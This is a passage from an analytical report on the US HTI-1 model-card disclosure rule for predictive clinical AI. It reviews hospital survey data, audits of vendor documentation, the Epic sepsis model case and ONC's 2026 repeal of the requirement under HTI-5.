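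The first results from the 2025 wave appeared in October 2026. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used answers from 2,203 of the 2,351 acute care hospitals that responded, a response rate of 55%. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive tools, and 57% used tools integrated into the record system. Use almost certainly did not fall as steeply as the change from 71% in 2024 to 57% suggests. The AHA had split its question into integrated and standalone tools, so some hospitals may have reclassified an app that opens from the record as standalone. Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" as non-use, while the 2024 figure excluded those answers. Counting every hospital that ONC excluded in 2024 as a non-user would by itself lower that year's figure to about 66%.

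Among hospitals using predictive tools in 2025, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% had models from a third party and 55% had models they had built themselves. Since 69% of American acute care hospitals used predictive tools, about half of all such hospitals used a model from their record vendor in the rule's first year. Vendors had to supply cards for these models and for some third-party ones, but the AHA's categories don't separate those third-party models from tools that a hospital bought on its own.

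The AHA did not ask hospitals why they chose a tool, but the pattern of use gives a clue. Richwine and colleagues estimated how much each hospital characteristic raised the chance of using predictive tools, holding the others constant. Membership in a hospital system added 24 percentage points, and using Epic's record system added 21. An operating margin in the top fifth added 13, and having 400 beds or more added 14 compared with a small hospital. High-margin hospitals were also 15 points more likely to build their own models and 7 points less likely to use their vendor's.

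A hospital's record system, which it usually bought years earlier and for other reasons, is a better predictor of whether it uses predictive tools than its finances are. Epic's customers may differ in ways the regression didn't control for, such as having more technical staff. Still, the result suggests that many hospitals simply turn on whatever tools come with their record software. Hospitals that used their vendor's AI also reported about two and a half more uses for AI than hospitals that didn't.

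The disclosure duty did not cover tools that hospitals connected themselves, so some departments were largely outside it. Of the hospitals that used AI to help read medical images in 2025, 73% got it only from sources other than their record vendor. Much of the generative AI that hospitals were adopting, such as software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded conversation, was also largely outside the duty. In 2024, 32% of hospitals used generative AI integrated with their records (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). In 2025, 77% used generative AI of some kind. Of these, 85% had tools from a third party and 61% had tools from their record vendor.

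Richwine and colleagues do not report results on testing, monitoring or accountability, although the AHA's 2025 survey asked about all three. A second analysis of that survey, *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also examines use rather than these topics. The published work on the rule's first year therefore omits the survey answers most relevant to whether hospitals changed their behavior.

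### The nearest the AHA came to asking about source attributes

No wave mentions source attributes, model cards or HTI-1. The closest question is in the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), which asks hospitals what share of their AI tools they have "information on the tool's development, testing, and use" for. The examples given are training data, test results, and intended and out-of-scope uses, which overlap heavily with the 31 fields. A second question covers the share of tools for which end users can see this information.

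Richwine and colleagues don't report these answers, which would be valuable. Even if they did, the wording would limit what anyone could learn from them. A hospital could have the information because its record vendor supplied a card, because it had demanded the facts in a contract, or because its own staff had built the model. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish these cases, and it has no question about whether anyone read the information or decided differently because of it. The answers also couldn't be compared with an earlier figure, since the ONC brief's list of 2023 and 2024 questions on predictive tools contains no such item.

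The following year's questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026) keeps the first question but drops the ones about end users and about who developed the hospital's models. Hospitals still report, for each use, whether a tool came from the record vendor or from "any other source", but the second category combines purchased tools with those built in-house. This makes disclosure harder to study, because a hospital has less need of a card for a model it built. The 2026 form does ask for the first time whether a sepsis algorithm is in routine use, so researchers will be able to count that kind of tool.

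### Why more testing after January 2025 would not show that the rule worked

If the 2025 answers showed that 79% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 70% did so for bias, that would not be evidence that the cards had an effect, because extending the 2023-to-2024 trend by one year gives the same numbers. A smaller rise would be just as hard to interpret, because the hospitals that weren't yet testing most of their models were often independent ones with few staff to do it, and progress might have slowed there anyway. Two earlier waves are also a weak basis for estimating a trend, and for monitoring there is only one.

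The earlier rise may include part of the rule's effect. ONC issued HTI-1 in December 2023, four months before the 2024 survey wave began, and some developers and hospitals may have started preparing in that time. If so, subtracting the earlier trend would understate the rule's effect. The gains were concentrated among Epic's customers, which fits equally well with early preparation by Epic and with its customers being better organized.

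More testing is also a doubtful sign that disclosure works. Missing external validation results might prompt one hospital to test a tool, while good results might lead another to skip a test it would otherwise have run. Both hospitals would have used the disclosure, but the changes in their testing would cancel out in the national average.

Researchers would normally separate a rule's effect from a rising trend by comparing hospitals the rule reached with similar hospitals it didn't. HTI-1 reached nearly every hospital at the same time, so there is almost no comparison group. The few hospitals without electronic records can't serve as one, because the AHA's questionnaire ends for them before the questions about AI.

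The AHA's answers also don't separate tools that came with completed cards from tools that didn't, because each hospital gives one answer on testing for all its predictive models. With the hospital-level data, which the AHA sells, one could compare hospitals that use only their record vendor's models with hospitals that use none of them, before and after January 2025. This is the best design the survey permits, but it is weak. In 2024, about a fifth of tool-using hospitals had no models from their record vendor. For-profit hospitals were heavily represented in this group, since only 25% of for-profit users had vendor models, against 89% of non-profit users. For-profit hospitals already reported testing at a rate of 83%. The comparison group therefore has little room to increase its testing, and its results may reflect the answers of a few chains, so it is a poor guide to what the other hospitals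 would have done without the rule.

One person answers for the whole hospital. If that person isn't the chief information officer, the AHA checks only whether the chief information officer has reviewed the form. Some answers suggest that respondents were guessing. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Chang and colleagues' figures show that the share of for-profit users with self-built models fell from 83% to 43% over the same period. That drop is more likely to reflect a change in who filled in the form, or in how a hospital chain interpreted the question, than so many hospitals abandoning their own models within a year.

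Respondents also have reason to overstate their testing, since responsible hospitals are expected to test their models. HTI-1 may have strengthened that incentive by making testing a more prominent topic, so reported testing could rise while actual testing stayed the same. Another survey, published in an August 2026 report and described by Pennic (2026) in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, gives some reason for caution. It found that 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment in which to test it. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a hospital can test a sepsis alert without such an environment, for instance by running it on last year's records. But "evaluated" in the AHA's question can mean anything from a study of thousands of past admissions to a brief look at the vendor's dashboard.

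Almost half of hospitals do not respond to these surveys. Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents are more often small, rural and independent than respondents. Analysts therefore give more weight to the small, rural and independent hospitals that do respond. This correction works only if those hospitals handle predictive tools the way nonrespondents do. They may not, because a hospital without the staff to fill in a questionnaire may also lack the staff to test a sepsis alert.

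## Audits and case reports: what the disclosures contained and who used them

The AHA asked hospitals whether they had information about their AI tools, but not what the information contained or what anyone did with it. Researchers have audited vendors' documents to see what they contain, and a few people who handle such documents have described how they use them. Little of this work concerns the HTI-1 cards. Each hospital chose who could open its cards, and outside researchers had no general right to see them. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 31 fields developers filled in.

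### What developers made public under HTI-1

Every developer had to post a public summary of its risk management online. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* compares the summaries of 35 developers. The summaries varied greatly in structure and detail, and many were incomplete, although certification bodies had passed all 35.

A certification body had to review each summary before issuing a certificate. For the cards, developers only had to attest that their software met the decision support criterion. If reviewers let thin summaries through, the cards, which nobody reviewed, may have been even thinner. But the cards had 31 named fields, which are harder to fill with generalities than a web page with no set form.

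Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), the market leader's summary, contains no performance figure for any model. It describes processes in cautious terms. For high-risk clinical models, Epic writes that it "may use" the methods it lists, including review by clinical experts. Epic also writes that it evaluates its models quarterly or twice a year to decide which to improve or retire. A hospital with the sepsis alert could learn that Epic had a review process, but not the results for that alert. The summary also leaves much of the checking to customers, who get software to test a model on their own patients before launch and monitor it afterwards.

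The same weakness had shown up elsewhere in ONC's program. Developers must also test how well their certified products exchange records in real use, and publish the results. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* examined the 2022 and 2023 results from the developers with the largest market share and concluded that most were not meaningful. It attributed this to certification bodies checking reports for completeness but not rigor.

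### Cards that researchers could read

The best audit of cards for hospital tools predates HTI-1. Epic had long given customers "model briefs", which resemble the leaflet in a drug package. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely used models, as they stood in March 2021, with 15 published guidelines on what such documents should report. Together the guidelines listed 220 different items, and the typical brief supplied 39% of those that applied to it.

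That percentage is a harsh measure, because 77 of the 220 items came from a single guideline each and several guidelines were written for clinical trials. The individual items are more informative, especially next to what HTI-1 later required:

| Item | Briefs that reported it, 2021 | Would HTI-1 have required it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use in care | 12 of 12 | Yes |
| Area under the curve | 12 of 12 | Some measure of validity, chosen by the developer |
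| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 | Only if the developer chose that measure |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 | Only if the developer chose that measure |
| Margin of error for performance figures | 0 of 12 | No |
| Performance in subgroups of patients | 4 of 12 | Some measure of fairness, chosen by the developer |
| Test on outside data | 4 of 12 | Yes, but "not available" was an acceptable answer |
| Who paid for the work | 0 of 10 | Yes |

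The rule would have closed two of these gaps, on funding and fairness, but not the one that matters most for setting an alert threshold, the missing sensitivity and specificity. Eight briefs did give the share of alerts that were correct. That share depends on how common the condition was among the developer's patients, so it may differ at other hospitals.

Epic improved its briefs because Stanford researchers had read them critically. After Lu and colleagues posted a draft of their paper, they talked with Epic's data scientists, and Epic added margins of error, its handling of missing data and more detail on its algorithms to the briefs. The paper doesn't report that Epic changed a model.

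Public summaries of AI medical devices seem to have similar gaps. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by Precoh founder Michael Craige, cites a 2025 analysis of the summaries that manufacturers file for the Food and Drug Administration's most common route to clearance. Most of these summaries lacked details on the study's design, how many patients it included and who they were.

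Outside medicine, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, audited 39 FactSheets, forms with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments asks AI vendors to complete. They scored each form on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what a tool was for, where 16 forms earned the top score. Twenty-two forms earned the bottom score on training data, and 22 did on testing. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Vendors who gave numbers had tested on private data, so buyers could not compare products. One vendor answered the performance question by reporting how much time its product saved in writing reports.

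FactSheets are voluntary and public, whereas HTI-1 cards were mandatory and visible only inside customers' software. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they withheld information from FactSheets because competitors could obtain anything they sent to a government. HTI-1 developers had less reason to worry about this, so their cards may well have been more complete. Some FactSheet vendors did not know what was in the training data because they had built their products on another company's language model. Developers of certified software who resell generative tools would have had the same problem.

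In the model briefs and FactSheets, vendors readily described what a tool was for but seldom described how it had performed on data other than their own. A hospital could use these documents to decide where to use a tool, but would struggle to tell from them which of two tools is better.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what happens when the organization that uses an algorithm has to make the disclosures. Since July 2023, employers who screen job applicants with automated tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

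The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it leaves employers substantial discretion to decide whether their software counts as an automated decision tool. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law, uses no such software, or concluded that its software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". In almost every posted audit, the tool selected each group at least 80% as often as the most favored group, which meets a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The same discretion may explain these good results, since an employer with an embarrassing result could decide that the law did not apply to it.

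HTI-1 had a similar loophole, because ONC left each developer to decide whether its product was predictive. A hospital that found no card for a tool could not be sure that the developer was required to provide one. Hospitals were better placed than job applicants in New York, though, because they knew what software they had bought and could ask about it.

New York also provides a rare report of a mandate changing whether organizations use algorithms. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that by September 2024 some employers had stopped using automated hiring tools or decided against them, although the city had brought no enforcement action and only about 25 companies had filed audits. The story doesn't establish how many employers did so. They were reacting to the duty to publish and the resulting legal exposure rather than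 to anything alarming in an audit. HTI-1 put no such duty on hospitals, so it gave them no comparable reason to stop using algorithms.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law and called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

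### The case of Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction tool involved Epic's sepsis model and happened before HTI-1. The model had a brief resembling a model card, and it was among the most widely adopted of the 12 models whose briefs Lu and colleagues audited. The brief covered 47% of the items in the original model card guideline from machine-learning research and 71% of those in a shorter guideline written for clinicians.

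Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Random guessing scores 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and reported a score of 0.63.

The size of that gap is easier to see in patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert score of 6, the model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays altogether. For every 1,000 stays, that comes to:

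| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Model raised no alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff who responded to every alert would have assessed about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it flagged only 183 that clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

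Epic objected that the test left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they go live. That objection is partly wrong, because tuning often means moving the alert threshold, which trades missed cases against false alarms but doesn't change the area under the curve. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could raise it. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported, in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

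Epic later made testing easier too. In May 2024 it released free, open-source tools that automate data collection and mapping, the slowest part of checking a model locally, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). Customers can use them to compare results across demographic groups. Epic released the tools after ONC had issued HTI-1 and before the cards were due. The rule may have encouraged the release, but four years of criticism from researchers and customers would explain it equally well.

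Michigan's hospital had already switched off its sepsis alerts, which came from a widely used predictive tool, by the time the test appeared in print. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reported that the hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and set off spurious alerts. The committee was responding to how the alerts behaved on its own wards.

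An HTI-1 card probably would not have exposed the problem before the Michigan test. Epic could have entered the same area under the curve as evidence of validity and written "not available" in the fields for outside testing. A careful hospital might have responded by running its own test. But eight of the 12 briefs described no outside test, so a hospital that used several Epic models would have seen the same gap on most of them and had no particular reason to suspect the sepsis alert.

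After 2021, a card could have told hospitals more. HTI-1 let a developer leave a field blank only while it lacked the information, and by then the developer had it. The evidence also kept growing. TechTarget describes a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, that found 22 outside evaluations of Epic's models, including the sepsis model, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. A chief medical officer at a small hospital who never reads research journals might have first learned of those results from the card. However, a developer with 22 evaluations to draw on and a free choice of measures could give the most favorable results first.

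No model card could have predicted the April 2020 failure at Michigan. *Flying Dark*, an account of the Lu study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that many models lose accuracy over time and produce more and more false alarms. HTI-1 required developers to describe how often they monitored their models, but the warning at Michigan came from the hospital's own monitoring.

### Who reads vendors' documents

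People who have worked with model cards in hospitals disagree about who they are for. ONC intended them partly for clinicians. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software companies to "show me the source attributes!"

Craige argues in The Regulatory Review that procurement officers, compliance leads and quality committees used the source attributes to compare vendors and audit tools already in use, and that the attributes were never meant mainly for clinicians. Nonalgorithmic takes the same view. But Craige does not name a hospital that compared vendors this way or a tool that fared worse as a result.

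Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* reports that Mark Sendak, a physician who led data science work at Duke University's health innovation institute, considers model cards useful to front-line clinicians who need a quick summary but insufficient for people deciding what to buy or how to install it. The article covers the Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems and other organizations that has published its own list of questions for vendors. According to Sendak, leaders at several institutions were already writing such questionnaires because vendors didn't give them enough information to make a purchasing decision. He has since co-founded a company that runs a marketplace for healthcare AI, so he benefits if hospitals distrust vendors' own paperwork, but the institutions did put effort into writing the questionnaires.

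Their contents suggest that buying committees want information a card lacks. The partnership's framework covers five areas, and only two, intended use and performance, closely resemble the source attributes. The other three are how the vendor secures, keeps and reuses patient data, what the tool will cost to install and run, and what the vendor must do after launch. HTI-1 covered how developers maintained a model, but not what the hospital would pay or who would fix a broken data feed.

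These questionnaires are the strongest sign that disclosure can matter to deployment decisions, because hospitals spent staff time to get information they could have done without. They are weaker evidence about HTI-1, because the hospitals asked during a purchase, when they could still decline to buy but had no right to a model card.

The most detailed interviews on how buyers use vendors' documents come from local government. Kuehnert and colleagues spoke with nine people at AI vendors and ten at public agencies, for about 20 hours in all. Vendors tended to treat the FactSheet as advertising, and one wanted more room to show how its product differed from competitors'. Agencies hoped to use it to judge quality but found too little information in it, and often relied on general security certifications instead. The form worked well for starting conversations early in a purchase. For example,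 an official who read that a vendor managed bias through "a mandatory human review process" could ask who did the reviewing and what they looked for.

Agency size seems to have mattered. In interviews, an AI program manager in a city of more than 500,000 people said training data was always on their mind. A finance specialist in a city of about 20,000 did not want technical detail and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" Two officials are a small sample, but the contrast resembles the one between large hospital systems with data scientists and independent hospitals that use whatever algorithms come with their record software.

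None of these accounts identifies a hospital that rejected a tool, kept it off a ward or switched it off because of an entry in a vendor's card. This is weak evidence that no hospital did so, because hospitals rarely announce the products they decline, and a committee that limited an alert to adult wards after reading the card would have had little reason to publish its decision.

An online handbook on AI governance at academic medical centers goes further than the other accounts. Its appendix titled *ONC HTI-1* states that the rule led several major centers to adopt model cards as the format for their own AI records, but it names none of them and cites no source. The handbook also refers to an intake checklist, the form a hospital fills in before it considers a new tool, on which the source attributes are a required item. The checklist is the handbook's own template, so it shows what the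 handbook recommends but not whether any center followed it.

The appendix also gets the law wrong in ways that would affect a hospital's behavior:

- It treats a hospital that builds its own readmission model as a developer with a duty to document all 31 attributes. HTI-1 let the hospital leave those fields empty.

- It counts any vendor that cannot supply the attributes as out of compliance. A company that sold a sepsis alert directly to a hospital generally owed it no card, as Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains.

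- It says clinicians had to be able to see the attributes without leaving their normal workflow. The rule required access only for the users whom the hospital selected.

A hospital that believed the handbook would have demanded cards from every vendor and written them for its own models, which is more than the rule required of anyone. HTI-1 may have influenced hospitals partly through this kind of misreading. If so, this effect would have been greatest at centers large enough to have a governance office whose staff read handbooks.

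Accounts from small hospitals are missing. The people who have written about vendor documents work at places like Duke, or at companies that sell to them, and the Health AI Partnership's members include Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente. Two ideas would spare smaller buyers from judging model cards alone. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* describes a workshop on AI purchasing in England's National Health Service, where participants suggested that national purchasing frameworks hold vendors' model cards and clinical evidence for all buyers to use. The Health AI Partnership planned to study Epic's testing tools at Duke and the University of Wisconsin, and promised to share the results with Epic so that the tools would work better in community and rural hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*.

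## The government's case for repeal, and the replies

Nobody has published an account of a hospital rejecting or restricting a tool because of an HTI-1 card, and ONC used the lack of published cases as an argument for ending the requirement. On December 29, 2025, just under a year after the cards were due, it proposed HTI-5, which would have removed or revised 41 of ONC's 60 certification criteria.

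ONC gave its reasons for dropping the source attributes in about a page of the Federal Register, the government's official journal:

- Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care.
- ONC knew of no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or edited one. It also knew of none that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.
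- The savings that ONC forecast in HTI-1 were not appearing.
- Companies that sold similar tools outside the certification program had no such duty, which developers called "simply unacceptable". ONC conceded that its legal authority was too limited to put all these tools under one policy.
- Developers found the requirements burdensome and harmful to innovation, and an executive order of January 2025 directed agencies to revise or rescind actions that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI.

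ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume in HTI-1 that the attributes would help hospitals and professionals decide whether to install or use a tool.

The executive order called for a review of what agencies had done under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump had revoked. ONC pointed out that it had proposed the cards more than six months before Biden's order, but added that many of its aims had matched that order's. Under such a directive, ONC might have dropped the requirement even if every hospital had read its cards, so the repeal is weak evidence that the cards failed.

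### Where the claim about clinicians came from

ONC cites the same page of one letter for both the claim about clinicians and the complaint about competitors. The Electronic Health Record Association, the trade group for companies that make health record software, sent the letter on April 16, 2025. Its members had to write the cards and pay for them.

The association's claim, as ONC reported it, was about clinicians' time and training and included no count of how often anyone opened a card. The association made it only three and a half months after the cards were due. Record companies may well know how little time clinicians spend on screens that aren't about a patient, but ONC cited no hospital, clinicians' society or study in support. ONC had itself encouraged the idea that clinicians would read the cards at the bedside, in a 2024 leaflet urging them to demand the attributes.

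Even if the claim is true, it does not support ONC's conclusion, which was about hospitals as well as clinicians. A nurse may have no time to read about a sepsis alert's training data, but the committee that approved the alert may still have read about it.

### How much "no evidence" proves

A lack of public evidence means more if somebody had the time and the duty to collect some. The dates suggest that hardly anyone had the time:

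| Date | Event | Months since the cards fell due |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2025 | The trade group writes to ONC | 3.5 |
| June and August 2025 | ONC makes the counts of certified products that it uses in the proposal | 5 to 8 |
| October 2025 | The AHA's 2025 technology survey closes | 10 |
| December 29, 2025 | ONC publishes the proposal | 12 |
| February 27, 2026 | Comments close | 14 |
| October 2026 | The first results of the 2025 survey appear; ONC finalizes the repeal | 22 |

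The AHA survey, which ONC funds, was the closest thing to national data on the question. When ONC wrote that no public evidence existed, the survey had closed about two months earlier and nobody had published any results from it.

HTI-1 also did not require developers or hospitals to record who opened a card or to report what they did next, and hospitals seldom publicize such decisions voluntarily.

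An invented example shows roughly how much the lack of published stories should count. Suppose that 200 committees changed a decision because of a card in 2025, and that each decision had a 1 in 500 chance of being written about by the end of the year. The chance of no story at all would be about 67% (0.998^200), compared with 100% if no committee had changed a decision. A lack of stories is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the cards did nothing, so a person who started out undecided should end up about 60% sure that they did nothing. If hospitals had been required to report such decisions, a lack of reports would have been close to proof that the cards did nothing.

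By contrast, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services checked its contractors and kept records during Medicare's recent trial of AI in prior authorization, the process by which an insurer approves treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, they show that the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Without these records, the public would have had "no evidence" of these problems either.

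ONC cited usage figures from developers' published test reports to show that certified software helped clinicians reconcile a patient's records with those arriving from elsewhere, as another part of its program required. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, and clinicians on Oracle Health's software rejected 2.69 million outside medications a month, which ONC read as a sign of active review. ONC cited no such figures for the source attributes and did not mention asking developers for any. A company whose software logs the screens that users open could probably have supplied them.

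Better usage figures might not have kept the card requirement in place, though. ONC proposed to remove the reconciliation requirement because it expected developers to keep such a widely used feature anyway. It proposed to remove a requirement on care plans partly because only 54 of 707 certified products had been certified for it, which it took as a sign of low interest. Since ONC treated both heavy and light use as reasons for removal, it could have cited heavy use of the cards as a reason to let the market supply them.

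The argument that savings had not appeared came too early by ONC's own schedule. ONC forecast in HTI-1 that hospitals would start to benefit in the third year after the rule, which means 2026 at the earliest. The lack of savings in December 2025 was consistent with that forecast.

ONC's argument from silence grew stronger after the comment period, which had given hospitals and their allies a reason to come forward with examples. One well-documented case of a card stopping a bad tool would have embarrassed the agency.

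### What commenters replied

ONC's docket lists 305 comments on the whole proposal. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them, and some argued that the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. That answers the argument that clinicians are too busy to read the cards, but it doesn't show that those teams read the cards or acted on them. Nonalgorithmic's account of the comments includes no example of a team that did.

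California's attorney general answered ONC point by point in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in the algorithms they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built the models, and important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias.

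These answers show that hospitals lacked information, but not that they would use it. A hospital that accepted a vendor's assurance might also file a card without reading it. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards were due, and the attorney general did not report how hospitals' answers changed afterwards. He wrote that providers had affirmed the importance of getting understandable information from vendors. His office was better placed than most to find a hospital that had switched off, restricted or tested a tool because of a card, but he named none.

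The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies that has designed its own model card. In March 2025 CHAI collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important, which is unsurprising from members of a coalition that promotes responsible AI. The California Department of Justice adds that CHAI put its cards into 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, "later in the year", although the post it cites dates from March 3. If those systems used the cards, that is some evidence that hospitals want the format. But the systems adopted CHAI's cards voluntarily, so the example is equally good evidence for ONC's belief that a market can supply disclosure without the mandate.

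One of the attorney general's examples better shows what a card could do. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The tool used past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated how sick they were. Under HTI-1, a developer would have had to state what value its tool produced. A committee that read "predicted cost" on the card of a tool meant to find the sickest patients might have asked why. An accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem, since the tool could have predicted costs very well.

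The attorney general argued that if hospitals found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. The Radiological Society of North America had likewise asked for a shorter set of disclosures. ONC took this approach to another part of the same criterion, which required developers to support predictive tools that drew on any item in a long federal list of standard data, including patients' phone numbers. After developers complained, ONC proposed to keep the requirement but apply it to fewer items. It did not explain why it could not cut down the 31 attributes in the same way.

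A shorter card would still have depended on developers' honesty. The attorney general mentioned a 2024 settlement with a healthcare AI company that Texas had accused of making false claims about its products to providers, and he conceded that an inadequate or misleading card would be of little use. He offered this as a reason to strengthen the requirement, but it is also a reason to doubt the cards as they stood, because no certification body checked what developers wrote in them.

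On competitors, the California Department of Justice accused ONC of a "lowest common denominator" approach. Nearly all acute care hospitals use certified software, so ONC's standards affect the whole industry, even where they aren't binding. ONC had the stronger argument on fairness, since a health record company that had to publish its sepsis alert's weaknesses was competing with companies that didn't, but this unequal treatment has no bearing on whether the cards worked.

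The attorney general also argued that the executive orders were not enough to justify the repeal. He cited two federal court decisions for the principle that a presidential directive does not excuse an agency from justifying a rule on its merits.

### What the final rule did

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, retreating from much of its proposal but not from its plan for the cards. It will remove 14 criteria instead of 34 and keep 39 of the 60 unchanged, including the privacy and security criteria it had wanted to abolish (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, Landi (2026) described the rule as significantly scaled back. ONC also postponed its changes to the information blocking rules, which forbid companies and providers to obstruct the exchange of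 health records (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

The EHR Association (2026), the trade group whose letter ONC had relied on, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and dropped some proposals the group had raised concerns about. Its statement does not mention model cards.

Repeal removes three duties from developers. They no longer have to supply the 31 attributes or provide a place in the software to read and edit them. They also no longer have to analyze and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supply, or keep their risk practices and attributes under review. Hospitals that build their own tools may also lose the blank form for documenting them, since certified software no longer has to include it.

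Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency in its response to comments but removed the requirement. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards goes further than the proposal, which cited only a lack of evidence, and Nonalgorithmic does not mention any measurement behind it.

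The third reason is stronger, because an agency that certifies record software is an odd choice to regulate clinical algorithms. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision support tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review. Repeal would leave only the nondiscrimination rule to cover those tools. That rule deals with bias, so a sepsis alert that misses two thirds of cases in every racial group could comply with it.

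ONC published the rule on October 28. According to GAO, it takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on January 1. The cards will have been compulsory for just under two years when the rule takes effect.

Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, writes that Epic and similar vendors have promised to keep providing model cards voluntarily, but gives no source. If Epic keeps its promise, many of the hospitals that had cards will still have them, and comparing Epic's customers with those of vendors that stop would be the first decent test of what the cards do.

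### How much of the saving comes from the cards

ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*, its summary page, presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers. The headline saving of $1.55 billion covers every criterion that ONC removed or revised. Pennic reports that it represents $108.1 million a year from 2027, forever, at a discount rate of 7%. Dividing the yearly amount by the rate gives nearly the same total:

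*$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = $1.54 billion*

Only about $760 million of that comes from the first ten years, which is the period ONC used for HTI-1's costs and benefits.

Press accounts do not separate out the saving from repealing the cards, but ONC's earlier estimate allows a rough guess. In HTI-1, ONC expected developers to spend $85 million to $678 million over ten years on the new decision support requirements. That is $8.5 million to $68 million a year, which would be 8% to 63% of the yearly saving. The share is probably toward the lower end, because developers had already paid to build the software before the cards were due, and repeal cannot recover that money.

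The saving Pennic describes is in developers' costs. Hospitals may spend more if they have to negotiate for the same facts or run tests to replace them. The AHA's response figures imply that about 2,900 of some 4,300 acute care hospitals use predictive tools. If each of those 2,900 spent an extra $2,900 a year, that would cancel the saving from the cards at the bottom of the range. Canceling the saving at the top would take about $23,000 each. That is a fraction of one analyst's salary but a lot of money for a rural hospital with 25 beds. If ONC is right that nobody used the cards, hospitals will spend nothing to replace them, so none of the saving will be offset.

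## Experiments on people who read labels and disclosures

ONC and its critics disagreed about whether anyone used the cards, and neither side had the records to settle it. Experimenters can avoid that problem by showing the information to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's understanding and choices with everyone else's. These experiments are an easier test of disclosure than hospital use was, because hospital staff first had to find the cards.

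### Drug facts boxes

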